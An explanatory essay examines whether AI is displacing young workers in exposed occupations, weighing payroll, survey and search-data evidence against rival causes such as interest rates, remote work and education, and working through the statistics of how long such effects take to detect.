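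Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Google recalibrated the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 it put the peak three weeks late, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes. Its estimate that winter was also more than double the official figure, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014). Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

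One common explanation is that news about flu led healthy people to search for it. Suppose 1,000 ill people usually make 500 searches, so the model estimates two ill people for every search. If news stories prompt healthy people to make another 500 searches, the estimate doubles to 2,000 although nobody else has fallen ill. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found a similar pattern in 2020–21, when flu searches still followed media coverage closely but their link to actual illness weakened.

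Much of the error was avoidable. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected each estimate using official and Google figures from the previous three weeks. This cut the error by 44 percent over five flu seasons and by 80 percent in 2012–13. Cleaning the search data can also help. Raw search data made Djorno and colleagues' forecasts of flu hospitalisations worse. But when they grouped similar queries, smoothed them and removed long-term trends, their national forecasts were 58 percent more accurate than forecasts made without search data.

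Unemployment forecasters can make the same kind of correction every week, when new claims figures come out. A search index of AI displacement could drift as far as Google Flu Trends did, and there is no official count of displaced tasks or jobs to correct it against.

### What a search could reveal about AI

A search for "will AI replace accountants" could come from an accountant who has just lost work, a student choosing a degree, a worried parent or a journalist. A rise in such searches might reflect fear or curiosity after a new AI model comes out. A search for "file for unemployment" is better evidence of a lost job but, like an unemployment claim itself, doesn't show whether AI was the reason.

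Searches may have one advantage over claims, because they include graduates looking for a first job. But Google Trends does not break searches down by occupation or age. Researchers could compare cities that have many exposed jobs with cities that have few, but the data are noisiest for small areas, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

Searches for "unemployment" are a more reliable guide to unemployment claims when the people searching want to file one. Most do after a hurricane, whereas news of a recession can by itself prompt searches. The Chicago Fed's *Initial UI Claims and Google Trends in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2023) examined Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in September 2022. A 1 percent rise in searches went with a 1 percent rise in claims, in line with earlier hurricanes. AI is constantly in the news, so searches about it, like those for flu in 2013, are more likely to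 reflect news coverage.

People can also now ask a chatbot how to claim benefits instead of searching. If a fifth of those who would have searched did this and other searches stayed the same, the index would fall by about 20 percent, and a forecast of 20 percent fewer claims, based on the hurricane result, would be wrong. If chatbots replaced a fifth of every kind of search, the index would not change, because it measures searches about benefits as a share of all searches. Hurricane Ian struck two months before ChatGPT's release, so economists would need to repeat the test with a later hurricane to see whether chatbots have weakened the link between searches and claims.

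### Does talk about AI come before changes in jobs?

Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, use online discussion of AI itself as the warning sign. They counted Reddit posts and news articles about uses of large language models and sorted them into 13 occupation groups, according to who was using the AI. They compared these counts with four monthly outcomes: Indeed's job postings index and, from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles, net hiring, time spent in a job and time between jobs. They conclude that discussion predicts changes in employment one to seven months ahead.

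Their main tool is a test of Granger causality. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve a forecast that already uses the other's own past. The test compares two equations, much as Choi and Varian did, where *y* is the outcome, *x* is the amount of discussion and *p* is the number of past months included:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *b*ₚ*y*ₜ₋ₚ

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *b*ₚ*y*ₜ₋ₚ + *c*₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + … + *c*ₚ*x*ₜ₋ₚ

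If the second equation improves the fit by more than chance would likely explain, *x* is said to Granger-cause *y*. This means that *x* helps to predict *y*, not that it causes it. For example, orders for school uniforms in July help to predict traffic near schools in September without causing it. The test also doesn't show whether more discussion is followed by more jobs or fewer.

The test doesn't establish the claimed seven-month lead. With *p* = 7, it shows whether the past seven months of discussion, taken together, improve the prediction, so a significant result could come mostly from last month's discussion.

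The analysis also covers only 25 months, from June 2022 to June 2024, and the second equation has 15 coefficients to estimate when it includes seven past months. An equation with that many coefficients can fit 25 points closely even if discussion has no real connection with jobs.

Cao and colleagues ran up to 728 tests, one for each combination of thirteen occupation groups, four outcomes, two sources of discussion and seven values of *p*. If discussion predicted nothing, about 36 tests would still be significant at the 5 percent level, or about 7 at 1 percent. The paper describes more than 40 significant results. Its general threshold is 5 percent, though its chart for job postings shows only results below 1 percent. It mentions no correction for the number of tests. Some of these results may be real, but there is no good way to tell which.

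Researchers can run into a similar problem when they build the index. Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025), in *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, made 120 versions of an unemployment signal from a Reddit forum about Europe. They plot the best-performing version against the official rate, which it follows well. That version uses 1,934 posts about unemployment over twelve years, about 13 a month, plus the comments on them.

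A common cause could also produce the pattern Cao and colleagues found. During these two years, interest rates rose, technology firms cut hiring, and discussion of AI surged after ChatGPT's release. Programmers were affected by the hiring slump and had good reason to talk about AI. Starting the analysis in June 2022 avoids the sharpest break in job postings, but the equations don't include interest rates or the state of the technology sector.

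The paper's best evidence comes from forecasts of months not used to estimate the equations. Cao and colleagues estimated each equation on a 10-month window of data, forecast one or three months ahead, then moved the window forward a month and repeated. Adding Reddit discussion improved one-month forecasts of job postings in eight of the 13 occupation groups. If the groups were independent, chance would produce about one such result at the 5 percent level. But postings fell in all 13 groups after mid-2022, so the eight results may largely reflect one shared decline. Each result also rests on at most 15 forecasts, because the data cover only 25 months and the first 10 are needed for estimation.

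More than two years of newer data now exist. Researchers could keep the same equations, extend the discussion counts beyond June 2024 and measure each occupation's postings relative to the national total. If discussion still improved the forecasts, a shared decline in postings would no longer be a likely explanation.

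## Is it AI, or the business cycle and other causes?

Jobs exposed to AI also differ from other jobs in other ways. Most are office jobs, many require a degree, and many can be done from home. Anything that has hurt such jobs since 2022 could have caused the 19 percent gap in ADP's records, even if AI had no effect. Economists have pointed to higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, a change in US tax law, remote work, a weak market for graduates and a general shortage of vacancies.

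### How another cause gets into the estimate

Suppose employment growth in an occupation depends on its AI exposure and on how much of the work people do from home:

growth = *a* + *β* × exposure + *γ* × remote work + error

A researcher who leaves remote work out of the comparison will, on average, estimate the effect of exposure as

*β* + *γ* × *δ*

Here *δ* is how much remote work rises, on average, when exposure rises by one unit. The second term is called omitted-variable bias.

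For example, suppose AI lowers young workers' employment growth by 5 percentage points in exposed jobs, and remote work lowers it by 20 points in jobs that people do from home. If those home-based jobs make up 70 percent of exposed jobs and 10 percent of others, then *δ* is 0.6, and the researcher finds an effect of −5 − 20 × 0.6 = −17 points, more than three times the true effect of AI.

The bias can also hide an effect. If higher interest rates lower growth by 20 points in rate-sensitive jobs, and these make up 10 percent of exposed jobs and 30 percent of others, *δ* is −0.2. The same AI effect of −5 points then appears as −1. A rival cause can therefore explain the gap only if it both hurts young workers' employment and is more common in exposed jobs.

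Researchers can remove the bias by adding the other cause to the regression, if they can measure it well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for the ADP firms they can follow from 2018. The table compares employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. An estimate of −0.179 means that growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth.

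| Added to the regression | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 | 0.036 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −0.178 | 0.041 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −0.173 | 0.040 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −0.152 | 0.046 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | 0.053 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote advertisements | −0.080 | 0.057 |

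Only the share of graduates makes a large difference. With all three controls, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, so the data are compatible with both the full gap and no gap.

### Interest rates and the timing of the fall

The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in four decades in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that these rises explain the fall in young people's employment better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI.

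Their main argument is that much of the decline came when few companies could yet have handed work to AI. In Lightcast's data, postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't let other firms build ChatGPT's model into their software until March 2023, and it launched a business version that August. Late in 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services.

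Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They consider these sectors especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Postings for exposed jobs fell more than other postings in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

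They argue that the youngest workers suffered most because any slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, shrinks the youngest age group first, as in the earlier example of a firm hiring fewer graduates.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. They use estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. If these estimates are right, *δ* is negative and omitting interest rates would tend to hide an AI effect. The paper also splits occupations at the median sensitivity to rates, and in both halves young workers' employment fell further in the most exposed jobs.

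This reply depends on a rather poor measure. Zens and colleagues estimated their effects from interest rate changes before 2020, which affected workers mainly through goods-producing industries. They used broader occupational groups than the exposure scores do, and they did not look at young workers separately. Their measure could therefore miss it if expensive borrowing made software companies stop hiring graduates in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study for its finding that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks hardest, but tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 are not necessarily the ones exposed to generative AI.

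Other attempts have not settled the question. Tucker estimates that interest rates explain up to a quarter of the fall, which leaves most of it unexplained. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also tried to measure sensitivity to interest rates, but their measure was too weak to confirm or rule out that explanation.

The strongest evidence for interest rates as an explanation comes from unemployment insurance data. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of being on unemployment benefits for 22 broad occupational groups in each state. This risk is usually lower in AI-exposed occupations, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022. A model using only AI exposure and the date of ChatGPT's release shows a large and highly significant increase in risk after the release.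 When the effect of exposure is allowed to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the increase specific to the period after the release is no longer significant.

That result shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead, but it doesn't prove that interest rates were the cause. The Federal Reserve's rate is a single national series that rose quickly in 2022 and then stayed high. Anything else that hurt office jobs on a similar schedule, such as a slump in technology hiring, would fit the data about as well. Unemployment was also unusually low in early 2022, so part of its later rise was a return to normal.

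High interest rates and AI would have affected the payroll gap differently after 2023. If high rates caused the gap, it should have stopped growing once rates stopped rising and narrowed after they fell, but in ADP's records it kept widening. Benefit claims did level off, but they measure job losses, while the payroll gap comes mainly from people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some combination of other factors contributed to the first part of the fall. High rates were probably one of them, but they are a weak explanation for why the fall continued.

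### The end of the pandemic boom

Employment in exposed jobs was already changing relative to other jobs before the Federal Reserve raised rates. Among 22- to 25-year-olds at ADP's clients, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

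Lockdowns probably caused much of the early swing. Restaurants and shops closed while office staff worked from home, and the closed businesses later hired again. Many technology firms also expanded during the pandemic and then cut back. If the fall were only a correction, it should have stopped when exposed jobs returned to their old level around November 2022, but it continued for more than three years.

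But the fall did not speed up after ChatGPT came out. It averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and about 0.4 points a month from then to June 2026. Reopening could have driven the fall in the first period and AI in the second, but the trend alone gives no reason to think a new cause began in late 2022.

A correction could also push young workers' employment below its old level for a while. A firm that hired too many graduates in 2021 can return to its normal size by hiring fewer than usual for several years. The 2021 recruits are now in their mid to late twenties, so the firm has fewer workers aged 22 to 25 than usual even when its total staff is back to normal. But this explanation becomes less plausible as time passes. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs at ADP's clients has grown by about 4 percent since November 2022, which is hard to explain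 if those firms still have too many staff.

Frank and colleagues found signs of the slump among new graduates too. They used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to calculate each graduating class's share of newly started jobs:

gap = 100 × (class's share of exposed jobs − class's share of all jobs) / class's share of all jobs

The gap compares a graduating class's share of newly started AI-exposed jobs with its share of all newly started jobs. If a class fills 8 percent of the exposed jobs and 10 percent of all jobs, its gap is −20 percent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than earlier classes at the same stage, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so their trouble was broader than AI exposure, although the data leave out graduates without a LinkedIn profile.

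### A tax rule for research

A change in US tax law could have made the technology slump worse. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the tax code required firms to deduct domestic research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years. Before that, they could deduct these costs all at once.

Suppose a software company has $1 million in revenue and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it has no taxable profit. Under a simplified version of the new rule, it can deduct only $200,000 of that spending in the first year, which leaves a taxable profit of $800,000. At a rate of 21 percent, it owes $168,000 even though it broke even before tax. A young company with little cash might respond by hiring fewer developers. Frank and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the effect on employment.

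Unlike AI, the tax rule should mainly affect software and research jobs, only in the United States, and have little effect on customer service. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop all computer occupations, their estimate for young workers barely changes, and it shrinks only slightly when they drop technology firms. Young workers have also fallen behind in exposed jobs in France and Denmark, where the rule doesn't apply. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, yet the gap in ADP's records has kept growing. The rule may have put some young programmers out of work, but it can't explain the general pattern. The same tests weaken the idea that the gap is only a correction by technology companies.

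### Remote work

New employees learn partly by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder when everyone works from home. They are also harder to supervise remotely. A firm that moves to remote work may therefore prefer people who already know the job.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared AI and remote work as explanations for the fall in juniors' share of new hires, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more suitable for remote work (a rank correlation of 0.77), so a study of one can easily pick up the effect of the other. When they looked at each separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When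 they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

They estimate that by 2025, about one in 20 new financial analyst jobs had gone to a senior worker instead of a junior one, compared with hiring of carpenters, who can rarely work from home.

They also matched firms and regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with others that had a similar mix of occupations. Those that offered remote work later hired relatively fewer juniors. This is better evidence than a score for how much of a job could be done from home. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so some of the apparent effect of remote work could come from AI.

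Errors in the exposure score could also exaggerate the role of remote work. These errors shrink the estimated AI effect more when a study controls for remote work, because it is so closely related to exposure, and some of the missing effect would be attributed to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the exposure score would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their results.

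In ADP's records, however, adding Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduces the estimate only from −0.179 to −0.152. Remote work should also do little harm in jobs that must be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Yet even among these jobs, young workers' employment has grown more slowly where AI exposure is higher.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and identify juniors by a label for each role's seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP's records and identify them by age. If a 35-year-old retrains and takes a junior post, the first method counts a junior hire and the second doesn't. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same workers.

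Remote work therefore remains a serious alternative explanation to AI, especially for the shift from junior to senior hires, though it is less convincing for the whole gap in ADP's records. Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

### Education as a rival or a channel

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the ADP estimate from −0.179 to −0.091. By the omitted-variable bias formula, the difference of −0.088 is the part of the original estimate associated with the graduate share. The interpretation of that part depends on why occupations with many graduates have done badly.

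Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. For example, school and university closures in the pandemic may have left them with weaker skills, or employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, education is a rival cause, and −0.091 is the better estimate.

Graduates may instead have done badly because of AI. Universities teach a lot of knowledge that people can write down, and language models learn the same kind of knowledge from text. If AI mainly replaces this knowledge, jobs that require a degree will lose the most work. Controlling for education then removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, so −0.179 is the better estimate. If both explanations are partly true, the true effect is somewhere between the two estimates.

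The data contain few occupations that would help researchers separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has more than 35 percent graduates, so researchers can't compare exposed graduate jobs with unexposed graduate jobs. That is also why the standard error rises from 0.036 to 0.053 when they control for education.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by analysing graduate and non-graduate jobs separately. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. This gap appears among workers up to age 30. A weak graduate market can't easily explain it, but the exposed jobs in this group are often clerical and the unexposed ones manual, so the two could have diverged for reasons other than AI. In occupations where more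 than 70 percent of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall, with only small differences by exposure. That looks more like a general problem for graduates, or like AI affecting nearly all of these jobs.

Two other findings complicate both explanations. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that young adults' employment rates have grown more slowly than other workers' at every level of education, so the problem extends beyond graduates. Frank and colleagues used course syllabi to measure how much of each graduate's education overlapped with tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found a first job faster than others, whereas we would expect them to take longer if AI had made their knowledge less valuable. But the differences were small, and students who choose such courses may differ in other ways.

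Education is the alternative explanation that casts the most doubt on the size of the AI effect. It could account for half of the gap in ADP's records, though nobody yet knows how much of that half is itself due to AI.

### Little hiring, little firing

US employers have recently hired few people and dismissed few. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) argues that such a market hurts young people most because they depend on new vacancies, while people with jobs can stay in them. Young adults' employment rate has fallen relative to that of prime-age workers since April 2023.

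If this were the whole explanation, young people should have trouble finding work in all kinds of jobs. That doesn't seem to be the case in ADP's records, where young workers' employment grew by about 10 percent in less exposed occupations. But the American Community Survey suggests that young workers in those occupations did better at ADP's clients than in the economy as a whole, so the payroll data may hide a more general weakness.

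Canadian evidence favours a general slowdown. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI explains the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). An earlier Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of jobs' exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette add that some trends began before AI was widely available, and that they can't separate its effects from those of population change, the aftermath of the pandemic and trade tensions with the United States.

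A hiring slowdown and an AI effect can happen at the same time. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes 45 percent of the fall in young workers' employment rate, and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate, to AI-related changes in labour demand. Other causes account for more than half of each change. These shares depend on how well the measure of AI-related demand separates AI from other influences on the same jobs.

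### The same pattern in 2001 and 2008

If a weak labour market alone can hurt young workers in exposed jobs, the pattern should have appeared before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen looked for it in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, using today's exposure scores to sort industries in earlier periods. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 and calculated a triple difference:

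(young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

Each term is a change in the logarithm of employment, so −0.10 means a fall of about 10 percent. Subtracting the older group removes anything that affects both age groups in exposed industries equally. The table covers the 21 states with data for all three periods. Each period runs from the year or so before the downturn, or before ChatGPT's release, to a little over three years later.

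| | Around 2001 | 2008–09 and after | Recent, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The recent triple difference lies between those from two earlier downturns, so young workers in exposed industries fell behind by about as much when generative AI played no part. The first downturn followed the collapse of many internet companies, and the second began in finance. Technology and finance both score highly on exposure today.

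Unlike the two earlier downturns, the recent period had no recession. In periods without one between 2004 and 2019, the triple difference nearly always lay between −0.084 and +0.083. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both downturns, whereas their employment has recently risen slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. A business-cycle explanation therefore has to account for a recession-sized effect on young workers without a recession. Very low hiring might explain it, since people who already have jobs would keep them.

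Meng and Chen also checked whether the result could have come from a slump in a few sectors. They shuffled the exposure scores among industries 999 times. When any industry could receive any score, the shuffled data almost never produced a triple difference as large as the real one. When they shuffled scores only within broad sectors, so that finance firms swapped scores with other finance firms, about 12 percent of the shuffles produced one that large. Something that affected whole sectors could therefore have produced much of the pattern.

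Past downturns are strong evidence against treating the age pattern as a distinctive sign of AI. A better candidate is the finding in ADP's records that young workers lost ground where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it as a complement. None of the other explanations would obviously produce this difference. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but their estimate was too imprecise to confirm the result and was sensitive to earlier trends.

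### Workplaces that encourage AI and those that don't

All these comparisons are between occupations or industries, and most of the other possible causes also affect whole occupations or industries, which makes them hard to distinguish from AI. Comparing employers solves part of this problem. High interest rates or a weak graduate market should affect similar workplaces whether or not they use AI, while an AI effect should be larger where staff use it more.

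*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records, which allows a comparison between workplaces that encourage staff to use AI and those that don't. Most Danish employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbot initiatives, but the fall in young Danes' employment in exposed jobs is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. This is the most direct evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of the decline.

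The Danish data do not rule out a moderate AI effect. Many Danes use chatbots even where their workplace doesn't encourage it, so the comparison is between workplaces with more and less AI use. Meng and Chen, in their study of null results, put the difference in use at about 35 percentage points. They say the data are also consistent with encouragement having reduced early-career workers' share of staff by up to 0.33 points, from about 8 percent, which would be roughly 4 percent of early-career jobs. If the effect grew in proportion to use, going from no users to all staff using AI could eliminate about 12 percent of those jobs.

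Comparing workplaces also misses effects that spread beyond individual workplaces. If employers everywhere hire fewer graduates because they expect AI to do the work later, hiring will fall equally at workplaces that encourage AI and those that don't. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a smaller change than building AI into the firm's own systems, as the customer service company did. The US firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied were recruiting people to build AI into their systems, and junior employment at those firms fell behind. The Danish and American results may differ because a firm can encourage chatbots without planning to need fewer people.

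## How large must displacement be, and how soon could it be seen?

Weekly data could reveal AI displacement within a month or two if it were large and sudden. Smaller or more gradual losses could take years to detect, because random error and ordinary changes in the labour market would hide them. National studies have mostly found no clear effect of AI on employment, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

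### From an event to a published figure

Suppose many employers cut the same kind of job on the first day of a month. The full change can't appear in a published figure until the reference period ends and statisticians collect and process the records. Many series also average several weeks or months to reduce noise. In a three-month average, a 3 percent drop appears as 1 percent after one month, 2 percent after two and 3 percent after three.

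| | Unemployment claims | California tracker | Canaries Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 1 week | 1 month | 1 month |
| Usual averaging | 4 weeks | 3 months | None |
| From end of period to publication | 5 days | About 12 days | About 2 months |
| Time until the full change appears | About 5 weeks | About 3½ months | About 3 months |

Weekly figures are mainly broad totals. Berger's roundup of 24 September 2026 covers unemployment claims, Indeed's job postings and ADP's weekly employment growth, but none of these counts young people in jobs exposed to AI.

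Seasonal adjustment can add a longer delay. It removes the seasonal pattern of earlier years, so if AI reduces the yearly intake of graduates, one summer of weak hiring could be a one-off or the start of a lasting decline. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds that graduates' unemployment is especially high in the summer months. Researchers who study new graduates therefore get their best data only once a year.

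### The wait for a clear signal

Even a figure published instantly would contain noise. In an invented example, a weekly index of employment in exposed jobs would stay at 100 if AI had no effect, except for random error. The error is independent each week and has a standard deviation of 3 percent. A researcher averages all the weeks since AI arrived and reports a drop if chance alone would produce an average that low at most 5 percent of the time.

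The researcher also wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop that is real. The number of weeks required is

weeks = ((1.645 + 0.842) × noise / drop)²

The value 1.645 sets the rate of false alarms at 5 percent, and 0.842 sets the power at 80 percent.

| Size of the drop | Weeks of data required |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 |
| 3% | 7 |
| 2% | 14 |
| 1% | 56 |
| 0.5% | 223 |

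A drop half as large takes four times as long to detect, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of weeks. Allowing five days for publication, the researcher could report a 3 percent drop after about two months and a 1 percent drop after more than a year.

### Why real series take longer

The example assumes the whole drop happens at once. If employment falls by 0.1 percent of its original level each week, the same test takes 28 weeks, by which time the drop has reached 2.8 percent. When employers cut back by hiring less, employment falls gradually. In the earlier example of an occupation where 3 percent of workers leave each month and hiring falls by a fifth, employment takes more than five months to drop by 3 percent.

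The example also assumes that the researcher knows exactly where the index would have been without AI, and that errors are independent from week to week. In practice, the researcher has to estimate that baseline from past data, which contain noise too, and a week that is too low often follows another that is too low. The table shows how long the wait becomes when either assumption fails.

| | 3% drop | 1% drop |
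|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 7 weeks | 56 weeks |
| Baseline estimated from two years of data | 7 weeks | 120 weeks |
| Baseline estimated from one year of data | 8 weeks | Never |
| Half of each week's error carries over to the next | 18 weeks | 166 weeks |

With only one year of earlier data, the chance of detecting a 1 percent drop never reaches 80 percent, because new data cannot remove the error in the baseline. More data also doesn't help separate the effect of AI from that of another cause, such as higher interest rates, that affects the same jobs at the same time.

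Even with ADP's millions of records, the estimates are quite uncertain, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare employment growth across 608 occupations, which grow at different rates for many reasons. Adding more workers in the same occupations would not remove that variation. The standard error of their basic estimate for young workers is 3.6 percentage points, so the smallest detectable effect is about 2.49 × 3.6, or 9 points. At the recent pace of about 0.4 points a month, a gap takes almost two years to grow that large.

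Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work raises the smallest detectable effect to about 14 points, but the adjusted estimate is only 8 points. If that were the true effect, a study with this much noise would detect it about 40 percent of the time.

The household survey is far noisier for such narrow groups. It includes 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, and estimates of their employment often move by 20 percent or more between months. If a simple random sample included 36 of these developers, the standard error of their count would be about 17 percent. Even with a known baseline and independent monthly samples, an 11 percent fall would take 15 months to detect. The real samples are not independent, because the survey interviews many of the same people in successive months.

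### False alarms

A government that monitors many series will see apparent drops even when nothing has changed. If it tests 20 stable series every week at the 5 percent level, it should expect

20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52 false alarms a year

In any given week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent if the series are independent. If each test uses an average that overlaps with the previous week's, false alarms tend to come in consecutive weeks, but the expected number is still 52 a year. Someone who tested all 730 occupations in the Canaries Dashboard every month would expect about 440 false alarms a year.

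A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. To expect only one false alarm a year from the 20 series, the government would have to test each series at about the 0.1 percent level. It would then take 16 weeks instead of 7 to detect a 3 percent drop, and 140 weeks instead of 56 to detect a 1 percent drop.

Another option is to act only when two sources both show a drop. If payroll records and job postings had independent errors, this rule would cut the expected false alarms from 52 a year to fewer than three, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a real drop from 80 to 64 percent. In practice false alarms would fall by less, because a slump in office hiring for any reason would affect both sources.

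### How a large loss disappears in a total

Young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so even a large loss among them barely affects wider averages. At ADP's clients, the 11 percent fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs reduced the age group's overall employment by about 6 percent, but total employment by a little under half a percent.

If the same proportions held across a private sector of 135 million jobs, the loss would be about 630,000 jobs over 43 months, or 15,000 a month. The payroll survey can't reliably detect a change that small, because a monthly change has to be about nine times as large to be statistically significant.

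Comparing exposed occupations with others helps only a little if the comparison includes workers of all ages. In the Canaries Dashboard's sample, young people held about 6 percent of the jobs in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, so a 19 percent shortfall among them lowers total employment in those occupations by about 1.2 percent. An analyst has to know in advance to look at young workers separately, and checking more age groups or occupations produces more false alarms.

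### National studies that find no clear effect

Several studies have used the household survey to look for an AI effect across the whole workforce. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks changes in the mix of occupations. Its first results, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, show that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

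The Yale tracker also uses a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of all workers and nurses rise from 5 to 7 percent, the index is 2 percent. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the occupational mix has been changing, but largely in line with a trend that began before generative AI. The index would not change if firms replaced junior programmers with senior ones, because both belong to the same occupation.

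A 2026 follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn at the Budget Lab uses data up to the first quarter of that year. It compares exposed occupations with a weighted mix of others to account for underlying differences between them. The follow-up also found no relation between AI exposure and changes in total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found a large gap for young workers in payroll data. Bharat Chandar, one of its co-authors, studied the national household survey separately in June 2025, and SIEPR cites that work as evidence that employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable. Dilution would produce this difference between the payroll and survey results.

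The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, compared unemployment rates instead. SIEPR extended that comparison to 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

Unemployment rates are a weak test because many displaced workers never become unemployed and others don't stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen, in their study of null results, assume that a quarter of displaced workers become unemployed. They also assume that 45 percent of unemployed people find work or leave the labour force each month. If AI displaced 1 percent of a group's workers every month, the group's unemployment rate would rise by

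1 × 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

and then stop rising. After a year, AI would have displaced 12 percent of the group, but unemployment would still be only 0.6 points higher. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test could detect a difference of about 1 point, so it would probably miss this.

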